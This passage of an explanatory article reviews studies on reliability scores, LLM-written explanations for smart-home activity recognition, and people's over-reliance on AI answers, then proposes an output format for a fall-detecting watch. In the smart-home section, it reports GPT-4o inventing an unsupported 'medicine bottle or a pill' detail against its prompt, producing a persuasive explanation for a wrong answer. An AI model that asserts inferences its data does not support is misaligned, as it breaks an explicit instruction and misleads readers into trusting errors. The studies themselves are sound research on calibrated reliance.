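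The researchers then added a reliability score from a separate model. With the better of two scoring models, Qwen corrected 44.8% of the errors. It also corrected about 19% of them when the score came from another patient, so part of the improvement came from Qwen being more cautious in general. Some of the remaining errors may have come from a wrong score, and others from the language model ignoring a correct one.

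Contradictory context had just as strong an effect. The model had correctly accepted a regular rhythm in 297 recordings, but adding a history of severe heart-rhythm problems made it reject the rhythm in all of them. The reliability score corrected 96.2% of these errors, and a score taken from another patient corrected about 74%.

### What people liked in smart-home explanations

Even a good threshold lets some wrong answers through, and the explanation then affects whether a reader notices. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, compared three ways of explaining activities from events such as a drawer opening or someone sitting on a chair:

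- DeXAR, a trained neural network, uses fixed rules to write a sentence about the events that mattered most to its answer.
- LLMExplainer gives DeXAR's answer and the same events to GPT-4o, which writes the explanation.
- LLMe2e gives GPT-4o all the events and has it choose the activity and explain the choice.

The researchers recruited 366 people online and used attention checks to exclude about a third. The remaining 247 rated explanations of one correctly recognised example of each activity on a scale from 1 to 5. On both datasets, LLMExplainer had the highest ratings, LLMe2e had slightly lower ones and DeXAR had the lowest. The paper plots the ratings but doesn't give averages.

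DeXAR and LLMExplainer explained the same answers from the same events, so the wording probably accounts for the difference. LLMExplainer's wording was also persuasive when the answer was wrong. In one case, DeXAR answered "taking medicines" when the person was watching television. DeXAR's explanation cited only repeated hand gestures and presence in the dining room. LLMExplainer added that the person was probably handling "a medicine bottle or a pill", although the prompt prohibited inferences that the data did not directly support.

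Fiori and colleagues worry that such explanations encourage over-reliance, where people accept answers they should question. Their examples make the concern reasonable, but the survey did not test it because participants saw only correct answers and never had to decide whether to accept one.

### Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did test reliance. Each of 320 people made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

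Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not raise reliance further. Removing emphatic language from an explanation may therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

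Explanations can also help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People recovered from 47.5% of wrong AI answers when they saw the model's explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. Their overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation and 48.5% with only the answer. Accuracy was 47.0% when they saw the model's probability without an explanation, so the probability alone did not help.

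The results probably differ because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas facts about a student only loosely predict a grade, however carefully someone reads them. Labeling noisy sensor data is more like predicting a grade, so an explanation should make clear what the readings don't establish.

Long explanations can also mislead readers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Past experience with a system can mislead people too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes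 and carried those beliefs into new tasks. Someone who has seen a system recognise sleep well may trust it too much about falls, so each answer needs its own statement of doubt.

### A short output format

In this invented case, an older person wears a watch with a microphone and a motion sensor. The top sound label is "Television" at step 1, "Thump" at step 2 (0.47) and "Television" again at steps 3 and 4. The motion label is "walking" at step 1 and "sitting down" at step 2, with none after that. A statistical model supplies the probabilities, and the threshold for naming an event is 80%.

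| Field | Output |
|---|---|
| Answer | Withheld: the readings do not show whether the wearer sat down or fell |
| Observations | "Thump" at step 2 (0.47); "walking", then "sitting down" |
| Leading answer | Sat down heavily, 60% |
| Rival answers | Fell, 30%; something else, 10% |
| Contrary readings | "Thump" is more common in falls than when people sit down; the "sitting down" label counts against a fall |
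| Missing readings | No motion labels at steps 3 and 4, so there is no evidence of whether the wearer moved afterwards |
| What would settle it | A reply from the wearer, or motion labels from the next 30 seconds |

Software can insert the observations and probabilities directly and list which readings are missing. The language model then only has to write the answer, the readings that count against it and what evidence would settle the question, so it has little opportunity to invent events. Readers also learn more from the figures than from "this may suggest a fall", which could be too strong a claim even with the hedge.

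A system that withholds an answer may still need to act. If missing a fall is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the system should call the wearer whenever the probability of a fall is above 2%. Here the probability is 30%, so the system should call immediately, even though it cannot identify what happened.

None of these studies tested this format. A builder could test it by showing some readers this format and others an ordinary explanation, with the same mix of right and wrong answers, and counting how often each group accepts right answers and wrong answers. If the format reduces acceptance of both equally, it has made readers more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.
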